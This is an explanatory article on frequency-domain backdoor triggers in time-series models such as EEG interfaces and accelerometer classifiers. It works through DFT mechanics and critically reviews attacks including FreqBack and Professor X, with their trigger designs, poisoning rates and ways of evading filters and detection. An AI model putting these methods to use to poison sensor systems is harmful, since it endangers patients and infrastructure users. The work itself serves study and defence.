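# Frequency-domain backdoor triggers in time-series and sensor data

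## What is a backdoor trigger in the frequency domain?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a trigger, which is a particular pattern or transformation of the data. The model works normally on all other inputs. In a time series, a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, an attacker can put the trigger in the waveform itself, for instance as a spike at a fixed moment, or in the spectrum, which describes the same series as a mixture of oscillations. A frequency-domain trigger changes the amplitude or phase of chosen frequency components, and in the waveform it often looks like a faint ripple running through the whole recording.

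Research on backdoors in neural networks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that labelled stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. Work on sensor data came later, and the possible harm depends on what the sensor controls. Some brain-computer interfaces turn EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, into commands for a wheelchair or a spelling device. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out that a hijacked speller could take away a paralysed patient's only means of communication. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked models that use accelerometer data from phones and watches to recognise activities or verify a person by gait. *Mind the Intention* (2026) deals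 with backdoors in the forecasts that guide the operation of power distribution networks.

### Poisoning and its measures

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some training samples and change the labels of those samples to a chosen target class. A model trained on the resulting data learns its normal task and also learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger.

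Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it should stay close to that of an honestly trained model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

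where *f* is the trained model, *T* applies the trigger to an input *x*, and *y* is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway, since a model with no backdoor would also get those "right".

Even with that condition, a success rate needs a baseline, because a trigger can confuse a model that has never seen it. To measure this baseline, Meng and colleagues trained models on clean EEG and then added their trigger, a train of narrow pulses, to the test trials. On a dataset of brain responses to spelling errors, one convolutional network with no backdoor put 28% of the trials with the strongest pulses into the target class. After poisoning, the figure was 99%, so the backdoor accounts for about 70 of those 99 points. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 0.640 to 0.635.

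That experiment added roughly 220 poisoned trials to 2,200 clean ones. Meng and colleagues call this a 10% ratio, although poisoned trials make up one in eleven of the whole training set. The ratio an attack needs also varies considerably between datasets. With EEGNet, a compact network for EEG, a 1% ratio gave an average success rate of 80% on a dataset of responses to flashed images, whereas the attack needed 6% to reach 60% on the other two datasets.

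These definitions fit forecasting models less neatly. Forecasting models have no class labels, so the backdoor makes the model predict future values chosen by the attacker. The poisoning rate is also harder to define, because training windows overlap. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that altering *k* consecutive steps affects *L* + *H* + *k* − 1 training windows, where *L* is the length of the history and *H* is the length of the forecast. If *L* and *H* are both 12, altering four steps affects 27 windows.

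Ordinary poisoning gives samples wrong labels, such as labeling a recording of someone walking as "running". Turner and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples can help find such samples. When they poisoned 100 of 50,000 images, about 20 of the poisoned ones were among the 300 images on which the classifier did worst. A clean-label attack avoids this problem because every altered sample keeps its correct label.

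The simplest clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to samples already in the target class, mostly fails because the model can classify those samples by their real features without relying on the trigger. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got above 50% success for only one class. They addressed this by slightly distorting the samples first, so that the real features became harder to use than the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes clean-label attacks as more realistic but says they typically need more poisoned samples.

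How much a wrong label matters is less clear for sensor data than for images. A person can see that a picture of a frog is not a bird, but few people could tell whether a stretch of EEG matches its label, and Meng and colleagues observe that users rarely look at the raw signal at all. However, ranking samples by a classifier's loss does not require anyone to inspect them by eye.

### Who plants the backdoor

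Some attackers can only contribute data. The victim collects recordings from outside sources, a few of them poisoned, and trains the model without the attacker's involvement. The attacker may know the model's architecture and can test the trigger on a substitute model, but can't be sure it will work on the victim's. Sensor systems are vulnerable to this because, as Obioma and colleagues note, forecasting models often learn from long histories assembled from distributed sensors and mixed sources. An attacker could also publish a poisoned dataset for others to download.

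Other attackers train the model and deliver it. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends an architecture to an outside trainer and accepts the finished model if it is accurate enough on a private validation set. A backdoored model passes because the validation set contains no triggers. Downloading a pretrained model carries the same risk. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes this stronger attacker for its method, FreqBack. FreqBack fits the trigger to the frequencies at which the model is most sensitive.

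Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, describe how a single attack applies to both cases. They alternate between training a classifier and training a trigger generator, a small network that produces a different pattern for each series. An attacker who delivers the model hands over this classifier and keeps the generator. An attacker who only supplies data uses the generator to poison samples, and the victim then trains a new classifier on them. Success in the first case is therefore weak evidence about the second, because nobody has tuned the victim's classifier to the trigger.

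The defender also has different material to inspect in each case. Someone whose training data was poisoned has the poisoned samples and can search them, while someone who receives a finished model has its weights and perhaps some clean data, but no example of the trigger.

Poisoning the training data achieves nothing until the trigger appears in the model's input during use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. With a sensor, the attacker must alter the stored readings or disturb the measurement itself. Meng and colleagues chose pulses partly because pulses resemble common interference, which an attacker could add while the EEG is being recorded.

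### From samples to frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a finite series as a sum of sinusoids. For *N* samples $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, the transform and its inverse are

$$X_k=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}x_m\,e^{-2\pi i mk/N}, \qquad x_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}X_k\,e^{2\pi i mk/N}.$$

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine in one term. To find $X_k$, the transform multiplies the series by an oscillation that completes *k* cycles over the window and adds up the products. The products reinforce each other if the series contains that oscillation and tend to cancel otherwise. The inverse transform recovers the original series exactly, so an attacker can edit the spectrum and convert it back to an ordinary waveform.

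Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the amplitude, or strength, of the oscillation, up to a scale factor. Its angle gives the phase, the point in the cycle at which the oscillation starts. The scale factor depends on convention. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, leaves the forward transform unscaled by default, as above, but can also divide it by $N$ or $\sqrt{N}$. Magnitudes from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same convention.

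The index *k* labels a frequency bin, one of the evenly spaced frequencies at which the DFT measures the series. Bin *k* is at $k f_s/N$ hertz, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate in samples per second. The spacing between bins is $f_s/N$, which is one divided by the window length in seconds. A 12 Hz trigger therefore falls in bin 24 of a two-second window and in bin 48 of a four-second one.

The highest frequency that the samples can represent without ambiguity is half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist frequency. When the series is real-valued, as sensor readings are, bins above this frequency add no information because coefficient *N* − *k* is the complex conjugate of coefficient *k*. An attacker who edits one coefficient must make the matching edit to the other, or the inverse transform will return complex numbers that no sensor could have produced. Changing "one bin" of a real signal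 therefore normally means changing such a pair.

Phase depends on when the recording starts. At 100 samples per second, starting one sample later shifts the phase of a 12 Hz oscillation by 43 degrees but does not change its amplitude. This matters to an attacker who cannot control when the window starts. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with their pulses, so they randomly varied the pulses' timing across the poisoned trials to train the model to respond regardless of alignment.

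### Why one bin fills the series and a pulse fills the spectrum

Both effects follow from the two formulas. In the inverse transform, each coefficient is multiplied by an exponential whose magnitude is 1 at every time step, so a change of size *D* in one coefficient changes every sample by an amount of size *D*/*N*. The forward transform likewise multiplies each sample by an exponential of magnitude 1, so a change of size *h* in one sample changes every coefficient by an amount of size *h*.

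David Donoho and Philip Stark proved a theorem in 1989 that quantifies the trade-off. Wigderson and Wigderson (2020), in *The uncertainty principle*, state that in a series of *N* samples, the number of non-zero samples multiplied by the number of non-zero DFT coefficients is at least *N*. If an attacker adds a trigger to a 200-sample series, a trigger confined to ten samples must therefore change at least 20 coefficients, and one confined to a single pair of mirrored coefficients must change at least 100 samples. However, the theorem counts every non-zero value, however tiny, so a smooth burst can still keep most of its energy in a short stretch of time and a fairly narrow band of frequencies.

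Repeating a short pulse is another compromise between concentrating a trigger in time and concentrating it in frequency. In the main experiments of Meng and colleagues, the pulses lasted 0.02 seconds and recurred every 0.2 seconds. A single pulse that short would spread its energy over a wide range of frequencies, but a regular train of them concentrates it at multiples of 5 Hz.

### A 12 Hz trigger worked through

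Suppose a sensor takes 100 samples per second and the model receives windows of 200 samples. Each window lasts two seconds, its frequency bins are 0.5 Hz apart, and the Nyquist frequency is 50 Hz. The signal has unit variance, so readings typically differ from the mean by about 1. The attacker adds a cosine of amplitude 0.05 at 12 Hz, which is exactly bin 24.

Adding the cosine changes no sample by more than 0.05. Theeosine's variance is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, about an eighth of one per cent of the signal's variance. But in the spectrum, the 200 small changes add up. The cosine splits evenly between coefficient 24 and its mirror image, coefficient 176, so each shifts by 0.05 × 200 / 2 = 5. The other coefficients don't change.

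A single spike with the same total energy looks very different:

| Trigger | Largest change to a sample | Samples changed | Change to each affected coefficient | Coefficients changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Hz cosine | 0.05 | 200 | 5 | 2 |
| Single spike | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 200 |

How useful the cosine is to an attacker depends on whether it is visible in the waveform, whether it survives preprocessing, and whether its concentration in frequency makes it detectable.

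A ripple of 0.05 is small by the standards of the field. Jiang and colleagues allow their trigger up to 10% of the signal's range, which would be 0.5 for a series spanning five units. Visibility also depends on the signal. The same ripple would disappear in a jagged EEG trace but might be obvious on a slowly changing temperature curve. Jiang and colleagues argue that fixed patterns are generally easier to notice in time series than in images, because a series has fewer values to hide them among.

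Preprocessing could remove the trigger before the model receives it. Meng and colleagues resampled their EEG to 128 Hz and then kept only 8 to 30 Hz for one dataset and 1 to 40 Hz for the other two. Both ranges include a 12 Hz trigger but exclude one at 45 Hz. Resampling the example series to 20 Hz would lower the Nyquist frequency to 10 Hz. The filter normally applied before resampling would then remove the trigger. Without that filter, the trigger would reappear at 8 Hz through aliasing.

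Whether a shift of 5 is conspicuous depends on what the signal already has at 12 Hz, not on how large the shift is beside a change of 0.05. If the signal is white noise, with variance spread evenly over all frequencies, a typical coefficient has a magnitude of about √200, or 14, and the trigger is hard to distinguish from natural fluctuations. It can even make the coefficient smaller if the two are out of phase. Many sensor signals, however, have most of their energy at low frequencies. If the power near 12 Hz is a hundredth of the white-noise level, the typical magnitude there is 1.4, and a shift of 5 is clearly visible. If the trigger always has the same phase, a defender with many poisoned windows can also average their coefficients, which preserves the shift while reducing the natural fluctuations.

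## How does an attacker choose which frequencies to perturb?

The choice of 12 Hz in the example above was arbitrary. A real attacker might copy interference that users already expect, such as mains hum, or pick a band that the victim's preprocessing probably keeps. Huang and colleagues' method, FreqBack, instead measures how strongly the model reacts to each frequency. The attacker can do this because they train the model before delivering it.

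### Measuring sensitivity one frequency at a time

The measurement, called a frequency heatmap, comes from image research. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied why some training methods make image classifiers better at handling noise but worse at handling fog. For each frequency, they added a faint wave pattern of that frequency to the test images and recorded the error rate. Hammoud and Ghanem (2022) used these heatmaps in *Check Your Other Door!* to choose frequencies for image backdoors.

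Huang and colleagues apply the idea to time series, but record the model's loss instead of its error rate. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It rises as that probability falls, even if the model still predicts the correct label.

To test bin *k* of a series with *N* samples, they set coefficient *k* and its mirror image to 1, set all other coefficients to 0, and apply the inverse DFT. The result is a cosine:

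$$U_k[m]=\frac{2}{N}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{N}\right).$$

This uses the standard DFT from the previous section. Both transforms printed in the paper have a negative exponent, so applying one after the other would reverse the series in time.

The heatmap value for bin *k* is the average rise in loss when the cosine, multiplied by a strength *λ*, is added to every series in a dataset *D*:

$$S_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(X,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f(X+\lambda U_k),y\big)-\ell\big(f(X),y\big)\Big].$$

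Here *f* is the model, *ℓ* is the loss, and *y* is the correct label of the series *X*. In the 200-sample example, setting *λ* to 5 makes $U_{24}$ exactly the 12 Hz ripple of amplitude 0.05. $S_{24}$ would then be the average damage this ripple does to the model's predictions.

If the data has several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer, the attacker tests every frequency in each channel separately. A gesture dataset with 315 time steps and three channels therefore requires 945 passes through the data. About half of these are redundant, because bins *k* and *N* − *k* produce the same cosine.

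An attacker can't tell from the heatmap how the model responds to a frequency at other phases, because every test cosine starts at its peak. Yin and colleagues flipped the sign of their patterns at random, which covers two opposite phases. The heatmap also measures only how far the model moves away from the correct label, not which wrong label it moves towards. It is therefore the same for every target class, and the attacker needs some other way to make the model predict the chosen class.

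### Turning the heatmap into a trigger

FreqBack computes a separate trigger for each series. The trigger is a spectrum *p*, with one coefficient for each frequency and channel, and the inverse DFT converts it into a waveform that the attacker adds to the series. The attacker finds *p* by gradient descent on an objective with three parts:

$$\min_p\;\; \ell\big(f(X+\mathcal F^{-1}(p)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert S_c-p_c\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\Big(\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert \mathcal F^{-1}(p)\rVert^2\Big).$$

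The first part of the objective is the loss for the target class, which falls as the model becomes more confident that the triggered series belongs to that class. The second pulls the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap, averaged over the *C* channels. The third penalises large triggers, in both the spectrum and the waveform. Huang and colleagues set *α* to 30 and *β* to 10.

The second part of the formula compares two different kinds of quantity: *S* is a rise in loss, and *p* is the strength of an oscillation. The size of *S* depends on *λ* and on the model. On a dataset of greenhouse-gas readings, one recurrent network's heatmap reaches about 200, while those of the other four models peak at around 1. Taken literally, the formula would pull that network's trigger towards a spectrum about 200 times larger than the others'.

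The weights indicate how closely the trigger should follow the heatmap. For a series with one channel, the second and third parts together are smallest when *p* is about three-quarters of *S*. With 14 channels, averaging weakens the heatmap's influence, and the best *p* is only about 18% of *S*. The first part then adjusts this shape to move the particular series towards the target class.

The attacker starts with a normally trained model and repeats three steps:

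1. Estimate the heatmap on the training data, using the current model.
2. Optimise a trigger for each sample that is to carry one.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean samples with correct labels and triggered samples with target labels.

After each round, the attacker computes new triggers for the updated model, so the model and the triggers adapt to each other. To attack the finished model, the attacker estimates another heatmap on the test data and optimises a new trigger for each test series.

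For this last step, the attacker needs a copy of the model and the complete window of readings. Computing the trigger then typically takes up to a tenth of a second per series. An attacker who can edit stored readings could do this, but one who adds interference during the recording could not, because the trigger depends on readings that the sensor hasn't taken yet.

### Results

Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on eight datasets, including smartwatch movements, EEG, gas readings and stock prices. The datasets contained series of 30 to 315 time steps with 1 to 14 channels, divided into two to eight classes. The tests covered five model architectures. BiRNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a series step by step. CNN and TCN are convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the series. DynamicConv combines convolution with self-attention.

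Every attack used 50% backdoor data and three rounds of training, which Huang and colleagues describe as an ideal scenario for the attacker. That share of backdoor data is far above the 1% to 10% in Meng and colleagues' EEG experiments, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker with a few poisoned samples could expect.

The comparison included three other triggers. The static trigger replaces a 15-step segment with random noise. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly adjusts the values of a series in the direction that favours the target class, within a limit of 0.3. TSBA is the trigger generator of Jiang and colleagues. The random-label setting gives each triggered series its own target, chosen at random from the wrong classes, while the single-label setting gives all of them the same target.

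| Attack | Target labels | Mean success | Range across datasets | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | – | – | 80% |
| Static | Random | 70% | 45–86% | 70% |
| PGD | Random | 82% | 62–99% | 75% |
| TSBA | Random | 34% | 12–79% | 71% |
| FreqBack | Random | 96% | 91–99% | 79% |
| TSBA | Single | 96% | 90–100% | 74% |
| FreqBack | Single | 99% | 97–100% | 79% |

FreqBack had the highest average attack success in both settings and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. With a single target, it beat TSBA by five points in clean accuracy and by under four in attack success.

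Some individual results were weaker. With random labels, FreqBack succeeded 74% of the time against the LSTM on the gesture data and 77% against the CNN on the smartwatch data. On two other datasets, FreqBack succeeded 81% and 84% of the time against the CNN, while the static noise burst succeeded 100% of the time on both but reduced clean accuracy more.

Success is also easier on some datasets. The EEG dataset has only two classes, eyes open and eyes closed, so a "random wrong label" is always the other class and any mistake counts as a success. All the attacks except TSBA did well there, including the noise burst at 85%.

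Huang and colleagues also compared FreqBack with TimeTrojan, from *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022). TimeTrojan treats trigger design as an optimisation problem with several competing goals, and the version they ran searches for solutions with a genetic algorithm. On three small datasets, it averaged 95% success with random labels, about the same as FreqBack, but its clean accuracy was two to six points lower.

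FreqBack's clearest advantage over TimeTrojan is speed. Generating triggers for the 352 training series in the gesture dataset took FreqBack 19 seconds, TSBA 28 seconds and TimeTrojan 34 hours. Across the three datasets that Huang and colleagues timed, FreqBack was roughly 2,200 to 6,500 times faster than TimeTrojan, partly because TimeTrojan processed one series at a time on a CPU. FreqBack was over five times faster than TSBA on the shortest series but only 8% faster on an epilepsy dataset with 206 time steps. Computing the heatmap took 6% of FreqBack's running time on the shortest series and 34% on the longest.

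### Is frequency mismatch the "root cause" of weak attacks?

Huang and colleagues argue that the "root cause" of earlier attacks' poor performance is that their triggers disturb frequencies to which the model is not very sensitive. If they are right, an attacker who ignores the heatmap should usually fail.

Their main example is the BiRNN on the smartwatch data. This model was most sensitive to low frequencies, but the static and PGD triggers mostly changed middle frequencies, and TSBA's changed middle and high ones. Even so, PGD succeeded 93% of the time and the static trigger 85%, while TSBA succeeded only 21% of the time.

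A simpler explanation for TSBA's failure, which Huang and colleagues also mention, is that its generator receives the series but not the target label, so it cannot tailor the trigger to the target class when targets are random. On the eight-class gesture data, TSBA succeeded 12% of the time with random targets, about the rate expected from guessing, and 91% of the time with a single target against the same smartwatch BiRNN. Jiang and colleagues, who designed TSBA for a single target, had reported 100% success in 19 of 39 experiments with 10% poisoning. Frequency mismatch could explain the difference only if TSBA's triggers moved to the right frequencies whenever the target was fixed, and Huang and colleagues offer no evidence that they do.

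The most direct test is FreqBack's ablation, which removed the heatmap term from the objective and reran the attack on seven datasets. Average attack success was 94.7% without the term and 95.3% with it. The effect on individual datasets ranged from −1.8 to +2.9 points, and clean accuracy rose by about one point on average. PGD averaged 82.9% on the same datasets, so FreqBack keeps nearly all of its lead without the heatmap.

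Huang and colleagues also tried confining the trigger to low or high frequencies. Using only high frequencies lowered success by one point on average and by four points in the worst case. The full method had the highest success on three of the seven datasets. These results are evidence against the idea that the wrong frequencies ruin an attack, especially because two of the five models were recurrent networks, which supposedly respond mainly to low frequencies. But each figure is an average over all five models, so a four-point drop could mean a 20-point drop in one model and no change in the others.

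Differences in trigger size may explain part of FreqBack's lead. PGD has a fixed limit on how much it can change a series, whereas FreqBack has only a penalty, which a large enough gain in the first part of the objective can outweigh. In the plots for the LSTM on EEG data, the spectrum of FreqBack's trigger reaches about 1.5 and PGD's about 0.2. For the BiRNN on epilepsy data, PGD's is larger, reaching about 0.6 compared with about 0.0015 for FreqBack's. Isolating the effect of frequency would require triggers of equal size.

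Some evidence suggests that a trigger can also work well without being fitted to the model. In one of Jiang and colleagues' baselines, a fixed pattern of mains interference repeated through the whole series succeeded 64% to 81% of the time. A fixed pattern at the start of the series succeeded 42% to 62% of the time. The patterns also differed in size, which could explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that spreading a trigger over the series may matter more than finding the most sensitive frequency.

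### Does the architecture determine the sensitive frequencies?

Even if the heatmap adds little to FreqBack's success, an attacker could still use it to learn which frequencies a model is sensitive to. Huang and colleagues found that recurrent networks were more sensitive to low frequencies, while the CNN and DynamicConv were more sensitive to middle and high ones. If this held generally, an attacker who knew only the victim's architecture could guess which frequencies to perturb.

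The evidence consists of heatmaps for all 40 combinations of model and dataset, which Huang and colleagues compare by eye. They do not report how much a heatmap changes when the same model is retrained. Their main example uses series of 30 time steps, which have only 16 distinct frequencies. They also trained the CNN and TCN with one optimiser (the rule for updating a network's weights) and the BiRNN with another, so the models differed in more than architecture.

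Training can change the heatmap considerably. Yin and colleagues compared image classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The normally trained one was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made the model much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify deliberately misleading inputs correctly, had a similar effect. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the model's input gradient, which covers all frequencies without testing each one separately.

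This is not a problem for FreqBack's attacker, who can measure the actual model. An attacker who can only contribute data would have to estimate the heatmap on a substitute model, and the estimate could be wrong if the victim adds noise during training. Huang and colleagues did not test this case, or one where the attacker has the model but not its training data. For the latter, *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) constructs a replacement dataset by applying targeted adversarial attacks to unrelated data.

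### A learned backdoor or an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular model misclassify it. The model does not need to have a backdoor. For example, Yin and colleagues found wave patterns that pushed the error rates of ordinary image classifiers above 90% while leaving the images recognisable.

FreqBack computes its test triggers much like adversarial perturbations. For each test series, it uses gradient descent on the finished model to find a change that produces the target label. It lacks a control that runs the same optimisation, with the same penalties, on normally trained models. Meng and colleagues measured the equivalent baseline for their pulses.

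Fine-tuning probably contributes, because it trains the model to give the target label to patterns of this kind, but how much of the 96% it accounts for is unknown. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with FreqBack's, reports an attack on models without backdoors that reached 27% success against an LSTM on the gesture data. FreqBack reached 74% against an LSTM on the same data. But 27% is too low to serve as the baseline, because the 2023 attack had no access to the model's gradients, and an attacker with that access would normally do better.

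As evidence that the model learns the trigger well, Huang and colleagues report that FreqBack's success rate on the epilepsy data fell only from 97% on training series to 94% on test series, while PGD's fell from 98% to 80%. They conclude that triggers guided by the heatmap generalise better. However, FreqBack optimises new triggers for the test series, so its drop could be small because the optimisation works on almost any series.

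Experiments on forecasting models show why triggers should also be tested on clean models. Obioma and colleagues measured how much a trigger increases the share of forecasts that land closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. The trigger from BackTime, the first backdoor attack on forecasting models, increased that share by 64 percentage points on poisoned models and 12 on clean ones, so most of the effect came from poisoning. The trigger from TDBA, an attack that varies the delay between the trigger and the false forecast, increased it by 19 points on poisoned models and 21 on clean ones, so poisoning did not make the trigger more effective.

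Another useful check is to fix the triggers and then train a new model on them, as Jiang and colleagues did with TSBA. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% on the model trained together with the generator to 82% on newly trained models. Huang and colleagues report no such test of FreqBack. They could also have tried a single trigger for all series, which would stop the attacker from tailoring the trigger to each input.

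No independent group appears to have repeated FreqBack's classification experiments. *BadTime* (2025), which presents an attack on long-range forecasting, and *TimeGuard* (2026), which studies defences for forecasting models, discuss FreqBack as earlier work.

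## Can a trigger be built without adding a foreign frequency?

The 12 Hz example added a cosine to the signal, and FreqBack adds a waveform fitted to the model. An added oscillation can stand out in the spectrum if the recording normally has little energy at that frequency. Researchers have tried to avoid this by copying amplitudes from a real recording or by changing only the phase of oscillations already in the signal.

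### Why a pulse train leaves lines in the spectrum

The pulse trigger that Meng and colleagues used on EEG shows what these methods try to avoid. Three numbers define it: the height *a*, the period *T*, and the duty cycle *d*, which is the share of each period for which the pulse is on. By Fourier's formula, the oscillation at the *n*th multiple of 1/*T* has amplitude

$$A_n=\frac{2a}{\pi n}\,\lvert\sin(\pi n d)\rvert .$$

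The pulses in the main experiments had a 10% duty cycle and spectral lines at multiples of 5 Hz. The amplitude of the 5 Hz line is therefore about a fifth of the pulse's height, that of the 40 Hz line is about a twentieth, and that of the 50 Hz line is zero.

EEG does not normally contain such a regular series of spectral lines, although weak pulses could still be hard to distinguish from natural fluctuations. Meng and colleagues used pulse heights ranging from 0.1% of the signal's standard deviation on one dataset to 150% on another.

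Shared spectral lines may also explain why the attack still works when the pulse trains used in training and testing differ somewhat. Meng and colleagues trained EEGNet on one pulse train and tested it with others. The success rate stayed high when they trained with a period of 0.1 seconds and tested with 0.2 seconds, or the reverse. Both trains have lines at 10, 20 and 30 Hz. Trains with a one-second period did worse on two of the three datasets, where a window of less than two seconds contains only one or two pulses.

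A single foreign frequency can be enough for a backdoor. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested a sine wave, a sawtooth wave and a random pulse as triggers on three EEG datasets and three convolutional networks. When they poisoned 5% of the training data, choosing the trials at random, the sine wave succeeded 82% of the time on average, the sawtooth 80% and the random pulse 92%. Choosing the trials more carefully, for instance those a clean model classifies most confidently, raised the sine wave's average to 94%. Foreign frequencies already work well as triggers, so the reason to avoid them is to escape detection.

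### Borrowing amplitudes from a real recording

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, build their trigger out of real EEG. Theirs is a clean-label attack by someone who contributes training data. It has a separate trigger for each class, which lets the attacker choose any output when the model is in use. The attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Pick one real EEG segment from each class to serve as that class's trigger.
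2. For each trigger, search for the electrodes and frequencies at which to apply it.
3. At those electrodes and frequencies, mix the trigger's amplitudes into other training segments of the same class.

If $X_k$ is a coefficient of the clean segment and $R_k$ the matching coefficient of the trigger segment, the new coefficient $X'_k$ has

$$|X'_k|=(1-\alpha)\,|X_k|+\alpha\,|R_k|,\qquad \angle X'_k=\angle X_k .$$

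The attacker leaves all other coefficients unchanged and applies the inverse transform. Liu and colleagues set *α* to 0.8, so four-fifths of the new amplitude comes from the trigger. The phase comes entirely from the clean segment. FIBA, an attack on medical images, had already mixed amplitudes this way.

Suppose the clean coefficient is 6 + 8i, with amplitude 10, and the trigger's amplitude in the same bin is 4. The new amplitude is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. Keeping the phase gives 3.12 + 4.16i, and the mirrored coefficient changes to match. In a 200-sample segment, this is the same as subtracting a cosine of amplitude 2 × 4.8 / 200 = 0.048 in phase with the existing oscillation. The change is about as large as the 0.05 ripple in the 12 Hz example, but it weakens an existing oscillation instead of adding a new one.

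The model can learn this trigger because the mixing makes different segments more alike. A second clean segment with amplitude 2 in the same bin would end up at 3.6, shrinking the gap between the two segments from 8 to 1.6. The attack adds no frequency that EEG lacks, but it makes the amplitudes at the chosen frequencies unusually consistent.

Liu and colleagues poison an EEG segment by keeping its phases and replacing some of its amplitudes with those of another segment. They argue that the result is realistic because all its frequencies come from real EEG. Each amplitude does come from real EEG, but the combination of amplitudes and phases is artificial.

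Like FreqBack, the method requires the complete window of readings, because the attacker must know a coefficient's phase to leave it unchanged. The attacker therefore cannot add the trigger as interference during a recording.

### Choosing the electrodes and frequencies

By default, the attack changes half of the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies. With 62 electrodes, there are about 4.65 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose half of them, which is too many to try them all. Liu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. A small network scores each electrode and frequency, and the attack uses the highest-scoring ones. The attacker trains a backdoored model with that choice, measures the result, and adjusts the network to favour choices with high rewards. The search runs for 250 rounds, although Liu and colleagues report good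 results within 50.

The reward is

$$R=\text{clean accuracy}+2\times\text{attack success}+0.3\times\text{smallest gap}+0.005\times\text{lowest position}.$$

The "smallest gap" is the distance, in DFT positions, between the two closest chosen frequencies. Rewarding a larger gap spreads the trigger over the spectrum, so a filter that removes one band is less likely to remove the whole trigger. The last term favours high frequencies, where Liu and colleagues expect changes to be harder to see. Widening the smallest gap by one position counts as much as 15 percentage points of attack success, so the search can select a more scattered trigger even if its attack is weaker.

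Liu and colleagues illustrate the reward with positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a ten-sample segment. This example is confusing because positions 7 and 9 in the DFT of ten real-valued samples are the mirror images of 3 and 1, so a high position is not always a high frequency. The filtering experiments suggest that the actual search did find high frequencies. When the search ran without the reward for spacing, removing everything above 30 Hz reduced the attack's success to chance on all three datasets.

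How much the search contributes is clear from a comparison on EEGNet:

| Method of choosing | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| Genetic algorithm | 83% | 100% | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning | 86% | 100% | 94% |

Reinforcement learning took between 1.8 and 5.2 hours, about a sixth as long as the genetic algorithm. A choice learned on one network also worked on others, with a loss of at most seven points.

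However, the published algorithm trains each trial model on the clean training data and scores it on the test data. An attacker who only contributes recordings would normally have neither dataset and would need substitutes. If the final results use the same test data, they are somewhat optimistic, because the search chose the electrodes and frequencies that did best on that data.

### How well Professor X works

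Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets, all cut into one-second segments. In the emotion dataset, 15 people watched happy, neutral and sad videos. In the motor-imagery dataset, nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The epilepsy dataset comes from 23 children and has four classes: before, during and after a seizure, and far from any seizure. They took the poisoned segments from one person, tested on another, and used the rest for training. For epilepsy, they used ten groups of segments in place of individual people.

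The four comparison attacks also have a separate trigger for each class. PatchMT sets the start of the segment to a constant value. PulseMT uses pulses of different heights, and CompMT shrinks the whole signal by different factors. AdverMT mixes the EEG channels in a different way for each class. The figures below are averages over EEGNet, DeepCNN (a deeper convolutional network), and an LSTM.

| Attack | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
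|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the trigger | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| PatchMT | 36% | 65% | 60% |
| PulseMT | 73% | 73% | 83% |
| CompMT | 43% | 77% | 51% |
| AdverMT | 38% | 25% | 26% |
| Professor X | 88% | 99% | 88% |

Professor X had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. The exception was DeepCNN on epilepsy, where PulseMT reached 89% and Professor X reached 83%.

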